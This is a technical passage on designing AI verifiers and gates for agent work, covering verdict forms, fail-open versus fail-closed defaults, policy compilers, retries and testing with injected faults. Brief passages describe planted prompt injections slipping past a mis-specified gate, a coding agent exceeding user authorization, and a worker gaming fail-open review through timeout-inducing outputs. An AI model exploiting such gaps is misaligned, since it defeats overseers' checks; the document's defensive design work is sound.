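*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair shared a specification and had one correct module and one faulty one, as confirmed by simulation. The verifier saw one module at a time and could not run a simulation.

False rejection rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Llama 3.3 70B missed 26.3% of the faulty modules, but the other 11 models missed at most 3.5%, so the catch rate was almost useless for choosing among them. GPT-4.1 even ranked ahead of Haiku on catch rate, missing 1.8% of the faulty modules compared with Haiku's 3.5%.

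In Mahmud's standard form, models gave the verdict first, then a confidence score and a short reason. Models without a separate reasoning phase therefore had to commit to a verdict before working through the circuit. In 15 replies, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma 4 31B, for example, marked a module "correct" and then wrote that it computed XOR when the specification called for XNOR. When the reason came first, all 15 verdicts were right.

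Mahmud tested the order of the fields separately from an instruction to trace the circuit step by step, using three models. Each cell gives the false rejection rate, then the share of faulty modules missed.

| Verifier | Verdict first | Verdict first, with tracing | Reason first | Reason first, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8%, 1.8% | 61.4%, 3.5% | 33.3%, 10.5% | 19.3%, 8.8% |
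| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5%, 2.6% | 58.8%, 3.5% | 23.7%, 13.2% | 18.4%, 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6%, 3.5% | 34.2%, 1.8% | 27.2%, 2.6% | 15.8%, 3.5% |

Having the verifier trace after its verdict tripled the length of its replies and did not improve accuracy on average. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points, and also telling the verifier to trace brought the total gain to 13 points.

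These gains reflect two different changes. GPT-4.1 mini mostly became less strict. Its criterion c moved from −1.01 to −0.09, while its d′ rose only from 1.85 to 1.98. With 114 modules of each kind, a rise in d′ that small could easily be chance. Gemma's d′ rose from 2.10 to 2.81, so it seems to have become better at telling correct modules from faulty ones. These values of d′ and c are calculated from Mahmud's counts. A designer who needs to catch nearly every fault might use the new form with Gemma but not with GPT-4.1 mini, which missed 3 faulty modules with the old form and 16 with the new one.

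The new form made little difference for models that already reasoned at length before replying. Haiku's false rejections rose from two modules to four, and its missed faults fell from four to two. Llama 3.3 70B rejected fewer correct modules, but the share of faulty modules it missed rose from 26.3% to 36.0%.

The order of the fields may also help explain the results on Python code. Jin and Chen prompted the model for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict unless the model had reasoned beforehand. Asking for reasons is therefore not necessarily harmful, but it is safer to have the verifier give them before its verdict.

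An instruction about strictness may have less effect than its wording suggests. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B their strongest prompt for leniency, its false rejection rate fell by only 1.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. They also found that conclusions drawn from one wording may not hold for others. An earlier audit followed by a neutral restatement had a reliable effect on only one of their three models under the main wording, but in 12 of 15 combinations of model and wording across all five wordings. A designer should try several equivalent versions of a prompt before attributing a change in error rates to one phrase.

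### Asking about what is missing

Unlike a false statement, a missing step gives the verifier no text to examine. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared how well people and models notice the two kinds of error. They took explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations and removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. They flagged 39% of the explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also flagged 15.5% of the intact explanations.

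Park and colleagues then gave a model verifier three versions of the question. The generic version asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined the three error types and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the verifier to check whether a premise needed for the judgment was missing. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

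| Question | Intact explanations flagged | Missing steps caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | d′ for missing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 |
| List of error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 |
| Targeted at missing steps | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 |

The list question more than doubled the share of missing steps caught, without raising the false alarm rate, and it also helped with the other two types.

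The verifier caught more missing steps with the targeted question than with the list, mainly because the question made it stricter. Under the signal-detection model, a verifier with the list could catch about 95% of missing steps if it also flagged half of the intact explanations. With the targeted question, the verifier caught 90% at that false alarm rate, and it caught fewer contradictions and invented details than with the list. Focusing on gaps may have led the verifier to report ones that weren't there and to miss other faults.

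The list named exactly the errors that the researchers had planted, and a designer will rarely have such a list. Park and colleagues note the circularity, since a verifier does best on errors its operator already suspects. A list drawn from a worker's past failures would be a reasonable start, but it could help much less with new kinds of failure.

Missing steps also seem to be common. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify errors in unedited explanations from six models, omissions were the most frequent type, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations.

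In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) found an even larger blind spot in four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters. The models read worked solutions and judged whether the answer followed. They passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which Madiraju had deleted a required step, and flagged at most 3.3% of intact ones. The largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step.

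Madiraju cautions that many of these passes may be defensible. The models were asked only whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer a missing line of arithmetic. The smallest Qwen model answered "VALID" to 148 of 150 items in one comparison, so it may not have been judging the solutions at all. The experiment shows that these models were insensitive to missing steps, but it doesn't measure how often they accepted invalid reasoning.

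The designer therefore has to decide whether a missing step matters and word the question accordingly. In the house-fund example, a verifier asked whether the Amazon total follows from the listed purchases could accept a report that lists only half of the February purchases. Asking whether the report includes every February Amazon purchase in the bank data lets the verifier check for omissions. The same applies to conduct. If a refund requires an identity check, the designer should ask the verifier where the action log records that check, not whether the refund seems reasonable.

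### A sample verdict form

A designer also has to decide how much one verdict covers. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) report in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* that longer batches of planned actions made verifiers reject more plans, both good and bad, without getting better at telling them apart.

The verifier fills in the form below from top to bottom, once for each requirement. The entries come from the house-fund report.

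| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The February Amazon total matches the bank data. |
| Evidence found | The saved report gives $1,147. The Chase lookup in the action log gives $1,832.48. |
| Named fault | The report understates the purchases by $685.48. |
| Verdict | Reject |

None of these studies tested this exact form, but each field addresses an error that they observed.

The verifier fills in the **Requirement** field by copying from the user's request, an agreed list of conditions or a policy. This prevents it from rejecting work for breaking a rule it invented. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations for false rejections and found that 14.1% relied on an added requirement. Mahmud's verifiers also invented rules about timing and reset style that were not in the specifications. Listing requirements separately also makes a missing item harder to overlook. Because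 the list may be incomplete, the verifier should use one final form to check whether anything else in the work conflicts with the user's full request.

**Evidence found.** The verifier records what it observed and where, both for requirements the work meets and for those it fails. This prevents a verdict based on a general impression. The evidence must also come from the work under review. Farrag let a coding agent run code while reviewing 300 programs, and it ran commands in 171 of those reviews. In 168 of them, it ran only its own fixed version of the program. Those runs could show that the fix worked, but not that the original program had failed.

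With a **named-fault** verdict, the verifier can reject the work only by stating which requirement it breaks and giving a specific failure, such as a wrong figure or an input that produces the wrong output. This prevents vague rejections. In Jin and Chen's data, 48.2% of the explanations for false rejections claimed a general logic error, often without an example that anyone could test. They recommend citing the violated requirement, giving a counterexample, and separating possible risks from confirmed violations. Under this format, the verifier can note a possible risk but can't reject the work on that basis alone.

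Asking the verifier to name the fault also shows when it has rejected faulty work for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of Mahmud's faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. In another case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but blamed a legal piece of code and never mentioned the reset. A worker that repaired only what they blamed would have left the reset fault in place.

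The verifier's verdict is accept, reject or, if the evidence does not settle whether the work meets the requirement, abstain. Putting the verdict last on the form keeps the verifier from choosing one before it has examined the evidence. The software should send back any form that rejects the work without naming a fault, or accepts it despite naming a confirmed fault. A program can detect those mismatches, but a verdict can also contradict the text of the explanation. In Jin and Chen's study, GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that the explanation supported. A person or another model has to read the entry to catch that kind of contradiction.

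## What to do when there is no clear verdict

A verifier that abstains has still returned an answer. But a verifier can also time out, crash or write something the software cannot read, which leaves the work with no verdict at all. If the designer has not chosen a response to these cases, the outcome depends on what the code happens to do after an error.

### Fail-closed and fail-open

A fail-closed gate blocks work unless the verifier approves it, and a fail-open gate lets work through unless the verifier rejects it. Both behave the same way when the verdict is clear, so a team may not learn which kind it has built until something breaks.

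The distinction goes back to computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes fail-safe defaults among its eight design principles, which means that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. If the designer of such a system forgets a case, the system refuses someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the designer instead lists who is excluded and forgets a case, someone who shouldn't have access gets it, and perhaps nobody notices. In the modern terms used in *Access Control and Authorization*, a set of Portland State University course notes, the first system fails closed and the second fails open.

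The wording of a single rule can set the default without making it obvious. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a company's written policy into rules, which a program checks before each of an agent's tool calls. A prohibition blocks a call while a condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until a condition holds. Suppose an airline does not allow changes to basic-economy flights. Written as a prohibition, the rule blocks a change if the booking is basic economy. If the program can't find the cabin class, that condition isn't met and the change goes through. Written as a precondition, the rule allows a change only after the program has confirmed a different cabin, so a missing record blocks it. The compiler prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization, but it compiled this clause as a prohibition.

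In one set of tests on workplace-chat tasks, the compiler attached a prohibition about a payment's "recipient" to a tool that has no field by that name. The rule therefore never fired, and attackers who planted instructions in material the agent read succeeded in 15 of 105 attempts. Yu and colleagues then had the compiler substitute a broader rule that checks whatever field names the target. After that, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%. Failing closed can block a lot of legitimate work when that work looks like what the rule is meant to stop.

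### The events a rule must cover

The table lists nine ways for a review to end without a usable verdict, with examples from the house-fund report.

| Event | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The bank lookup takes longer than the verifier's time limit | Retry with more time |
| Crash | The verifier's program stops on a damaged spreadsheet | Retry once, then repair the file or the program |
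| Unreadable verdict | The model writes a paragraph instead of filling in the form | Ask for the form again |
| Input too long | The action log exceeds what the model can read | Let the verifier search the log |
| Missing evidence | The software did not save the result of the Chase lookup | Fetch the data from the bank |
| Exhausted budget | Three requirements are still open when the tokens run out | Start a new session for those three |
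| No applicable check | The report contains a forecast, and no check covers forecasts | Send it to a person |
| Abstention | Two stored goals could both be the house fund | Get evidence that tells them apart |
| Change after approval | The worker edits the total after the verifier accepts the report | Review the new version |

Some unclear results can pass for a clear verdict. If the software cuts a long log without marking the cut, the verifier may accept the work without knowing that it saw only part of the record. Sauron (Sanayei and colleagues) adds a marker and the original length whenever a reply is too long to show in full. A result of "no applicable check" can also be mistaken for a pass, because many programming languages treat "every check passed" as true when the list of checks is empty.

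The following pseudocode covers all nine events. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and the code changes if any part of the file changes.

```
function decide(work, evidence, policy):
    copy = read-only copy of work
    id = fingerprint(copy, evidence, policy)

    run verify(copy, evidence, policy) within the limits
    if it times out, crashes or exceeds a limit:
        return HOLD and the cause

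    if the result is unreadable or is for a different id:
        return HOLD and the cause
    if the verdict is REJECT and names a fault:
        return REJECT and the fault
    if the verdict is ACCEPT
       and the list of required checks is not empty
       and every required check passed
       and fingerprint(copy, current evidence, current policy) = id:
        release copy
        return RELEASED

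    return HOLD and the cause
```

The software releases work only if the verifier has explicitly passed that exact version, and holds it in every other case. This default matters most because it covers any case the designer forgot. The software also releases the copy that the verifier read, not the worker's live file, so the worker can't change the report between the verdict and the release. For an action, the copy is the exact command with its arguments. The evidence includes the records that the verdict relied on, because they can change. For example, a refund that was permissible at noon may not be at one o'clock if the customer has received the money by then.

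In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose similar protection for financial answers. They want to tie each approval to the claim, a snapshot of the evidence, the policy version and the proposed action, but have not yet built this.

NOMOS goes further and makes each approval valid for only one attempt. If a user confirms a booking change and the change fails, the agent must ask for a new confirmation before trying again. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent retrying on its own could drift far from the call the user approved. The rule also blocks some calls that seem reasonable. Yu and colleagues replayed the gate over recorded runs that the benchmark had scored as successes, and asked another model about 109 calls the gate would have refused. The model classed 57 of them as permissible, and 48 of those disagreements were over whether one "yes" covers a whole batch of announced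 changes. A designer could reduce these refusals by letting a confirmation list several exact actions, each of which the agent may carry out once.

### What existing verifiers do when in doubt

FinVerify checks numerical claims by financial agents. A model extracts the figures, dates and units, and fixed rules determine which of five groups of checks apply. For example, one group checks that a source was public by the date in question, and another that the agent used the right formula. FinVerify accepts an answer only if every required check passes, and rejects it only if a check establishes a violation. Otherwise it abstains, including when no check applies or when the only failure comes from a heuristic, such as a model's estimate of whether a passage supports a claim.

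Guan and colleagues tested it on 357 answers to multi-step questions, of which 190 were wrong. The table gives the outcomes. The split of the abstentions was calculated from the published totals.

| FinVerify's verdict | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 21 | 69 |
| Reject | 135 | 65 |
| Abstain | 34 | 33 |

A fail-closed gate using these verdicts would release 90 answers, 21 of them wrong. A fail-open gate would release 157, 55 of them wrong. Failing closed lowers the share of released answers that are wrong from 35% to 23%, but it releases only 69 of the 167 correct answers.

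FinVerify rejected 65 correct answers, so an "established" violation can be mistaken. The checks are fixed programs, but a model supplies their inputs, and a program that receives the wrong reporting period can report a violation that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues did not analyze these errors individually. A model judge that simply accepted or rejected each answer rejected only 12 correct ones but accepted 120 wrong ones. FinVerify had an advantage in this comparison because it could read company filings that the judge could not, and its checks came from a study of the same 190 wrong answers.

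Letting a verifier abstain protects correct work from rejection when evidence is limited. On FinQA, a set of questions where both verifiers had only a passage and a table, the judge rejected 333 correct answers and abstained 24 times, while FinVerify rejected 46 correct answers and abstained 83 times. When FinVerify could check answers against figures companies had filed with the US securities regulator, it abstained on only four of 600.

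If the budget runs out, Sauron's investigator gets one last turn to give verdicts from evidence it has already verified, and any criterion still undecided counts as unmet. Sauron cannot abstain, so a criterion that is impossible to decide as written also counts as unmet. An unreadable reply from the model that checks claims counts against the claim. Sanayei and colleagues designed Sauron partly to supply training rewards, and this default keeps a worker from earning a reward for something the verifier could not confirm. However, a good run may count as a failure because the verifier ran out of budget, although Sauron rarely rejected clean runs in the test with planted faults.

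Generous time and token limits help reduce the number of unfinished reviews. By default, a session with 12 criteria gets 70 minutes and about two million tokens. Sauron also marks verdicts that rest on missing evidence, so that anyone counting unmet criteria can tell bad work from unfinished review. People review its notes on criteria that can't be decided.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer, and rejects a command if it cannot confirm that every option exists. The program tests whether the command is well formed, whether the named tool exists and whether the tool's help text lists each option. The first two tests are exact. They caught half of the invalid commands and rejected none of 1,986 valid ones. Adding the option test raised the catch rate to 95.8%, but the program then rejected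 10.0% of valid commands. Every false rejection involved a real option that the program had failed to find in the help text.

Althoubi therefore had the program accept one ambiguous kind of option, a single dash followed by several letters. The false rejection rate fell to 7.0%. The catch rate stayed the same, but the test could not have shown a drop because none of the invalid commands contained such an option. In the recommended setup, only the exact tests block a command, and a doubtful option produces a warning. This protects the agent from needless interruptions, but the program blocks only half of the invalid commands, and the agent must heed the warnings about the rest.

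Althoubi's program applies a code edit only if it finds one clear match for the surrounding code, and otherwise rejects it. In 8,320 trials, it put one edit in the wrong place without detecting the error, while edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after the lines had shifted. The strict rule also meant that the program applied only 51% of edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a method that accepts approximate matches.

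The two defaults make sense together because the mistakes have different consequences. A bad command option often produces an error message that the agent can use to fix the command, whereas an edit in the wrong place produces no message, and the agent continues as if the edit had worked. Some bad options do damage without producing an error, which is a reason to let doubtful commands through only where an error would be visible.

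### Gates that apply a fixed rule

When a program can decide whether a requirement is met, there is little room for doubt. A deterministic gate is a program that applies a fixed rule to a proposed action, so the same input always gives the same verdict, whatever the worker or the user argues.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built four such gates for a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. When the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 78% of its failures left incorrect data in the database without any error message. Before each change, a gate reads the booking and checks the proposed call against the policy. One gate checks whether the fare, timing and insurance permit a cancellation.

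In one task, the user makes false claims to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. The gate checks the booking record, so the user's claims don't affect its decision. Across all 50 airline tasks, the gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger set of new runs. But a blocked agent does not always recover. In another task, the gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent failed all five attempts.

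A fixed rule can also be consistently wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's correct solutions. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them forbidden. A gate for baggage charges blocked 42 calls, 40 of them legitimate.

If one of these gates crashes, the software logs the error and allows the call, so a bug in a gate can't create new false rejections. That is reasonable in an experiment that measures whether gates help an agent finish its tasks. In a live system, a crash in the cancellation gate would let through the cancellations it is meant to stop, so a designer should probably hold calls when that gate crashes.

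Yu and colleagues compared their compiled gate with a model verifier that read the whole conversation before each change to the airline's database. The agent succeeded on 47.6% of single attempts with the gate and 47.2% with the verifier. It succeeded on all five attempts at a task 32.0% of the time with the gate and 38.0% with the verifier, but neither difference was statistically significant. The verifier required 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average. The gate required no model calls while the agent worked. With a smaller local model as the verifier, the five-attempt success rate fell to 16.0%.

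Writing the rules is harder than running them. One clause requires an agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything. The compiler first turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform the authentication. A fail-closed gate enforcing that rule would have stopped every customer at authentication. Without the compiler's automatic checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. A rule can pass those checks and still be wrong. One telecom rule banned requests for payment while a bill was overdue, so it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful recorded runs.

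*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) uses fixed checks and requires every agent run to end with either an answer that passed them or an abstention that names the stage that failed. For example, a coding agent might stop and report that its second edit failed three times because the patch did not apply. Whoever receives that message knows what to repair and which earlier edits to keep.

In a pilot on questions that require several lookups, agents without verification stopped only when they reached a step limit or the provider's token limit. A version with fixed checks answered correctly in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two. This is weak evidence, because the ten runs were five questions asked twice with identical results. The checked version also had a safeguard against repeating the same action, which alone may have prevented endless loops. Still, recording the cause of every stop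 adds almost no overhead, and without that record the software can't distinguish a brief network failure from a requirement that no available evidence can settle.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is an extreme case of fail-closed review. It receives a mathematical statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. It needs no explanation from the author and rejects a proof that is only nearly right. If a step is missing or the checker runs out of time, the statement remains unproved.

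The proof assistant Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with a placeholder, and it processes the file with only a warning. A gate that checks only for errors could accept an incomplete proof, so it should also check that the proof uses no placeholders or extra assumptions.

A proof checker cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a worker has to prove that its program sorts a list, and the statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, so the checker will accept the proof. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original request, and they may be unsure for the same reasons as in any other review. Proof checking still helps, because a short statement is much easier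 to review than a long proof.

### What each default costs

Suppose a gate handles 1,000 items, of which 10% are faulty, and 20 items get no verdict. If 10% of those 20 are also faulty, a fail-open gate releases two faulty items, while a fail-closed gate holds back 18 good ones. But reviews may fail most often on hard items, where faults are also more common. If 40% of the 20 are faulty, the fail-open gate releases eight faulty items and the fail-closed gate holds back 12 good ones.

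Suppose there are N items, a share u of them get no verdict, and a share q of those without a verdict are faulty. Releasing the items without a verdict (fail-open) lets through Nuq faulty ones, while holding them back (fail-closed) blocks Nu(1 − q) good ones.

To put these numbers in context, the table shows the mistakes the verifier would make on the 980 items it does review if it caught 90% of faults and rejected 20% of good work.

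| | 10% of unreviewed items faulty | 40% of unreviewed items faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items the verifier accepts | about 10 | about 9 |
| Extra faulty items that fail-open releases | 2 | 8 |
| Good items the verifier rejects | about 176 | about 178 |
| Extra good items that fail-closed holds | 18 | 12 |

If faults are concentrated in the unreviewed items, fail-open nearly doubles the number of faulty items released. Fail-closed adds only about 7% to the good work that the verifier already stops. But if the verifier rejected only 2% of good work, holding 18 more good items would double the number of good items stopped.

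It is unclear how strongly faults cluster among items without a verdict. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), two models judged the answer options for medical exam questions and could choose "unknown". They reported lower confidence when they did, which suggests that abstentions fall on harder items. In the FinVerify results, however, 51% of the answers that led to an abstention were wrong, almost the same as the 53% of all answers. On a smaller set of 67 financial answers, the figures were 41% and 33%. A designer can measure the clustering by having people check a sample of the items without a verdict, separately for each cause, because timeouts may be close to random while abstentions are not.

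The calculation also assumes the rate stays at 2%, but if the verifier's provider has an outage, every item goes without a verdict. A fail-closed gate then stops all the work, which people will notice within minutes, while a fail-open gate lets everything through unreviewed, and nobody may notice unless the software raises an alert. A fail-open gate should therefore switch to holding work once the share of unreviewed items passes a set level.

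A fail-open gate also lets a worker get around review. If long outputs make the verifier time out and only released work earns a reward, training could favor long outputs without anyone intending it. None of these studies tested for this, and Althoubi's analysis assumes an agent that makes mistakes but does not try to defeat the check.

### When holding the work does harm

Holding work back is safe only if the delay does no harm. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, but people inside can get out, because a locked exit during a fire could kill someone.

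An AI system may also need different defaults for opposite actions. Suppose a bank's agent detects that a thief is using a customer's card and proposes to freeze it, but the verifier is down. The freeze should fail open, meaning it goes ahead without a verdict, because waiting lets the thief keep spending and the bank can quickly lift a mistaken freeze. Unfreezing a card should fail closed, meaning it waits for approval, because a mistake would give the thief access again.

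Fail-open makes the most sense for actions that prevent a growing loss and are easy to undo. The designer should list these actions in advance and limit their scope, for instance to one card at a time. The worker shouldn't decide whether a case is urgent, because a confused or manipulated worker could then skip review by calling any case urgent.

### Retries, second opinions and reversible releases

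The recorded cause of an unclear verdict can guide the next step, and most work needs neither immediate release nor an indefinite hold. A retry suits a timeout or a malformed reply but helps much less when the verifier lacks evidence. Ranjan and colleagues tested this by running the medical questions a second time whenever GPT-5.5 had marked an option "unknown". In the main experiment, the second run included definitions of the uncertain terms from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. The share of correct verdicts rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, and GPT-5.5 was then right about 64 of the 95 options it had marked "unknown". In a smaller test on 100 questions, a second run without the definitions changed one verdict in 400, a gain of 0.2 points that could easily be chance.

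The definitions may not explain the whole improvement. A gain of 4.2 points is about 168 options, so more than half of the improvement came from options on which the model had not abstained. The prompt for the second run also told the model that exactly one option was correct and instructed it to compare them. The result still agrees with Sheshanarayana and Goli's earlier finding that restoring a hidden record recovered far more lost verdicts than asking again.

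The software should limit retries and stop at the first clear verdict. If it retried after each rejection, a verifier with a 10% chance of accepting a particular faulty item would have a 27% chance of accepting it at least once in three independent tries (1 − 0.9³). The software should also save the attempts that gave no clear verdict, since an item that needed five tries may deserve a closer look even if it was eventually accepted.

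A second verifier can take over when the first is unavailable or can't read the material. If the second accepts the item, the item has had one complete review, like any other. But if the first verifier abstained, a second model that reads the same records may just guess where the first declined to. A verifier with access to new information, such as a program that can query the bank, is more useful in that case.

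A person can settle questions of interpretation that can't be resolved from the records, such as which of two stored goals the user meant. Whether this is practical depends on how many items people have to review. In the example above, they would receive 20 per 1,000, but at FinVerify's abstention rate on the multi-step questions they would receive 188. They can work faster if the software shows them the open question and the evidence already verified, rather than just the whole run with a warning. The queue also needs a default for when reviewers are away or miss a message, and that default shouldn't be approval.

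The last option is to release the work in a form that the software can take back. It could save the new house-fund report as a draft next to the old one, or keep an email in the outbox for an hour while the review continues. The software cannot take back a payment to a stranger or an email that has already been sent.

Work still needs a completed review even if its release can be reversed. Althoubi points out that systems that undo a change after an error can't catch a silent failure, because nothing triggers the reversal. An understated Amazon total raises no error, so a report that is withdrawn only if someone complains may stay wrong for months. The software should set a deadline when it releases the work and restore the old version if no reviewer has accepted the new one by then.

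## Testing a review protocol before relying on it

A designer who has settled the records, the question and the fallback rules still does not know how many faults the protocol will miss. Published error rates give only a rough idea, because they change with the worker, the kind of work and the wording of the prompt. The designer has to measure error rates on local work, and the test should run the whole protocol, including the software that gathers the evidence. In a pilot for the code-review replication, Farrag found that the evidence shown to reviewers listed every program from one benchmark as impossible to load, because of a wrong function name.

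### Collecting real errors

The best test cases are errors the worker has already made, such as reports that users corrected, actions that users refused and runs that failed a later test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often the verifier accepts the worker's actual errors. A verifier that catches most errors may still accept those of a particular worker, for example because both consult the same outdated source.

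Collections of known errors leave out the ones nobody noticed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an action classifier on 52 real cases in which a coding agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits actions that an employee wrongly approved and nobody flagged, which a verifier might also find hardest to catch. The bias is worse if the cases come from the current verifier's rejections, because it has caught every one of them. People can recover some of the missing errors by checking a random sample of past work, including work that passed.

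The designer should set aside part of the collection before anyone adjusts a prompt, because a verifier tuned on the cases used to test it will look better than it is. Sanayei and colleagues used 50 separate runs to choose Sauron's evidence types and budgets, and stopped changing its prompts before the main tests.

### Injecting errors into correct work

Serious errors are rare, so most teams will have to make more test cases by planting faults in correct work. Each faulty copy needs a control, made by editing the same original without adding a fault. If the tester edits only the faulty copy, the verifier may react to signs of editing instead of the fault. For the house-fund report, the faulty copy could contain the wrong Amazon total, and the control could reword the same sentence with the correct total.

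Sanayei and colleagues did something similar. In one family of faults, they gave the faulty run an added claim about an action the agent never took, and the control an added claim about an action recorded in the log. They also checked for edits that would not have made the run wrong. For example, before deleting a tool call, they made sure the log contained no identical successful call.

The types of fault planted to test a review protocol should come from real failures. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models reason about software vulnerabilities, checks that its categories of error occur in real model output before planting them.

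The faults used to test the protocol should also be varied, so it is safer to have several models and people write them. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that models' programming errors are tightly clustered while human errors are more diverse, and that tests built mostly from model-generated data often fail to detect human-written bugs. Review of an AI worker needs to catch model errors rather than human ones, but faults written by a single model could still be much narrower than another model's real mistakes.

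### Why injected and natural errors give different results

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real actions but 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The two sets contain different kinds of misconduct, so the whole gap may not be due to one set being real and the other synthetic.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected errors by annotating recorded runs from two agent systems, one that answered research questions and one that repaired software. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors in 148 runs, an average of 5.7 per run, whereas an injected case usually has one. On natural work, a verifier therefore has several chances to catch an error and reject a faulty run, but finding every error is harder.

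Sauron caught 97% of planted faults, but on TRAIL it located 73% of the errors in the research runs and 43% in the software runs. It got both the location and the category right for only 44% and 10%, respectively. Each planted case came with a question about one specific fault, such as whether a certain tool call had succeeded, while TRAIL required a search of the whole run for 21 types of error. Because the tasks differ, the drop doesn't measure how much harder natural errors are to catch. But a designer should not expect a catch rate on pointed questions to carry over to an open search.

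TRAIL's errors are not entirely natural either. To provoke more errors in the software runs, Deshpande and colleagues limited the length of the agent's output and pushed the agent to explore.

Injected faults can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Sanayei and colleagues deleted some actions but kept their results, whereas a real worker that skips a step will often leave no result, and a verifier can notice that. The designer should report injected and natural errors separately, because natural errors give a better estimate of performance on real work, while injected ones are useful for comparing versions of a protocol and testing it on rare faults.

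### Fixing the scoring rule in advance

The scoring rule should be in writing before the first run, because small scoring choices can change the conclusion. In Song's comparison of reviewing models, 14 calls crashed, timed out or returned unreadable text, and the software first scored them as reviews that had found nothing. Eight of the 14 came from one condition, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the artifact without the original request. Withholding the request raised that model's F1 by 0.9 points when the failures were scored as zero and by 3.0 points when they were excluded.

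When testing a complete protocol, the designer should apply the protocol's own fallback rule, so a timeout on a fail-closed gate counts as a rejection. The designer should also report the share of items that received no verdict. Otherwise, a gate that stops faults by crashing could look like one that detects them.

If the verifier returns a list of findings, the rule has to define when a finding matches a known error. Song's program gave three points for naming the right line, up to four for shared keywords and one for the right type of error, and it accepted any match with at least two points. A reviewer could therefore get credit for criticizing a variable name on a line where the actual error was counting Saturdays as business days. The program also counted a finding as a false complaint if it identified a real defect that nobody had planted. Song did not check the matches by hand. People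 should read a sample of matched and unmatched findings without knowing which version of the protocol produced them.

A simple way to check the scoring program is to feed it verdicts from a dummy verifier that always accepts and another that always rejects. Both should get a J of 0. In Sanayei and colleagues' fault suite, a verifier that marked every requirement as met would score 0.08, and Archipelago scored no higher. The always-"met" verifier would score above 0 because "met" was the right verdict for both the faulty run and its control in one of the 13 families.

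### Checking the labels

Sauron disagreed with the human labels on 65 of 2,586 requirements, and Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65. In 48 of them, Sauron read the requirement more strictly than the annotators did. One requirement was to give the next Amazon Prime billing date, May 22, 2026. The report contained "next billing May 22", which the annotators accepted and Sauron rejected because the year was missing. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about the evidence, and the rest were about what the requirement meant.

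Because better evidence can't settle that kind of disagreement, the designer has to ask users whether they care about the year, and then reword the requirement or correct the label. People disagree about such cases too. The two annotators gave the same label to 95% of the requirements before a senior colleague settled the rest, and Sauron matched 97.5% of the final labels. When agreement is already this high, a slightly higher score may mean only that a verifier's interpretation of ambiguous wording matches the annotators'.

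In 14 of the 48 strict readings, the requirement described bad behavior, such as an unrequested change, and Sauron reported a violation where the annotators saw none. The scoring treated every "unmet" requirement as a fault, so these 14 complaints about acceptable work counted as missed errors and made up two thirds of the 21 in the results. Rewriting every requirement so that "unmet" means a fault prevents this.

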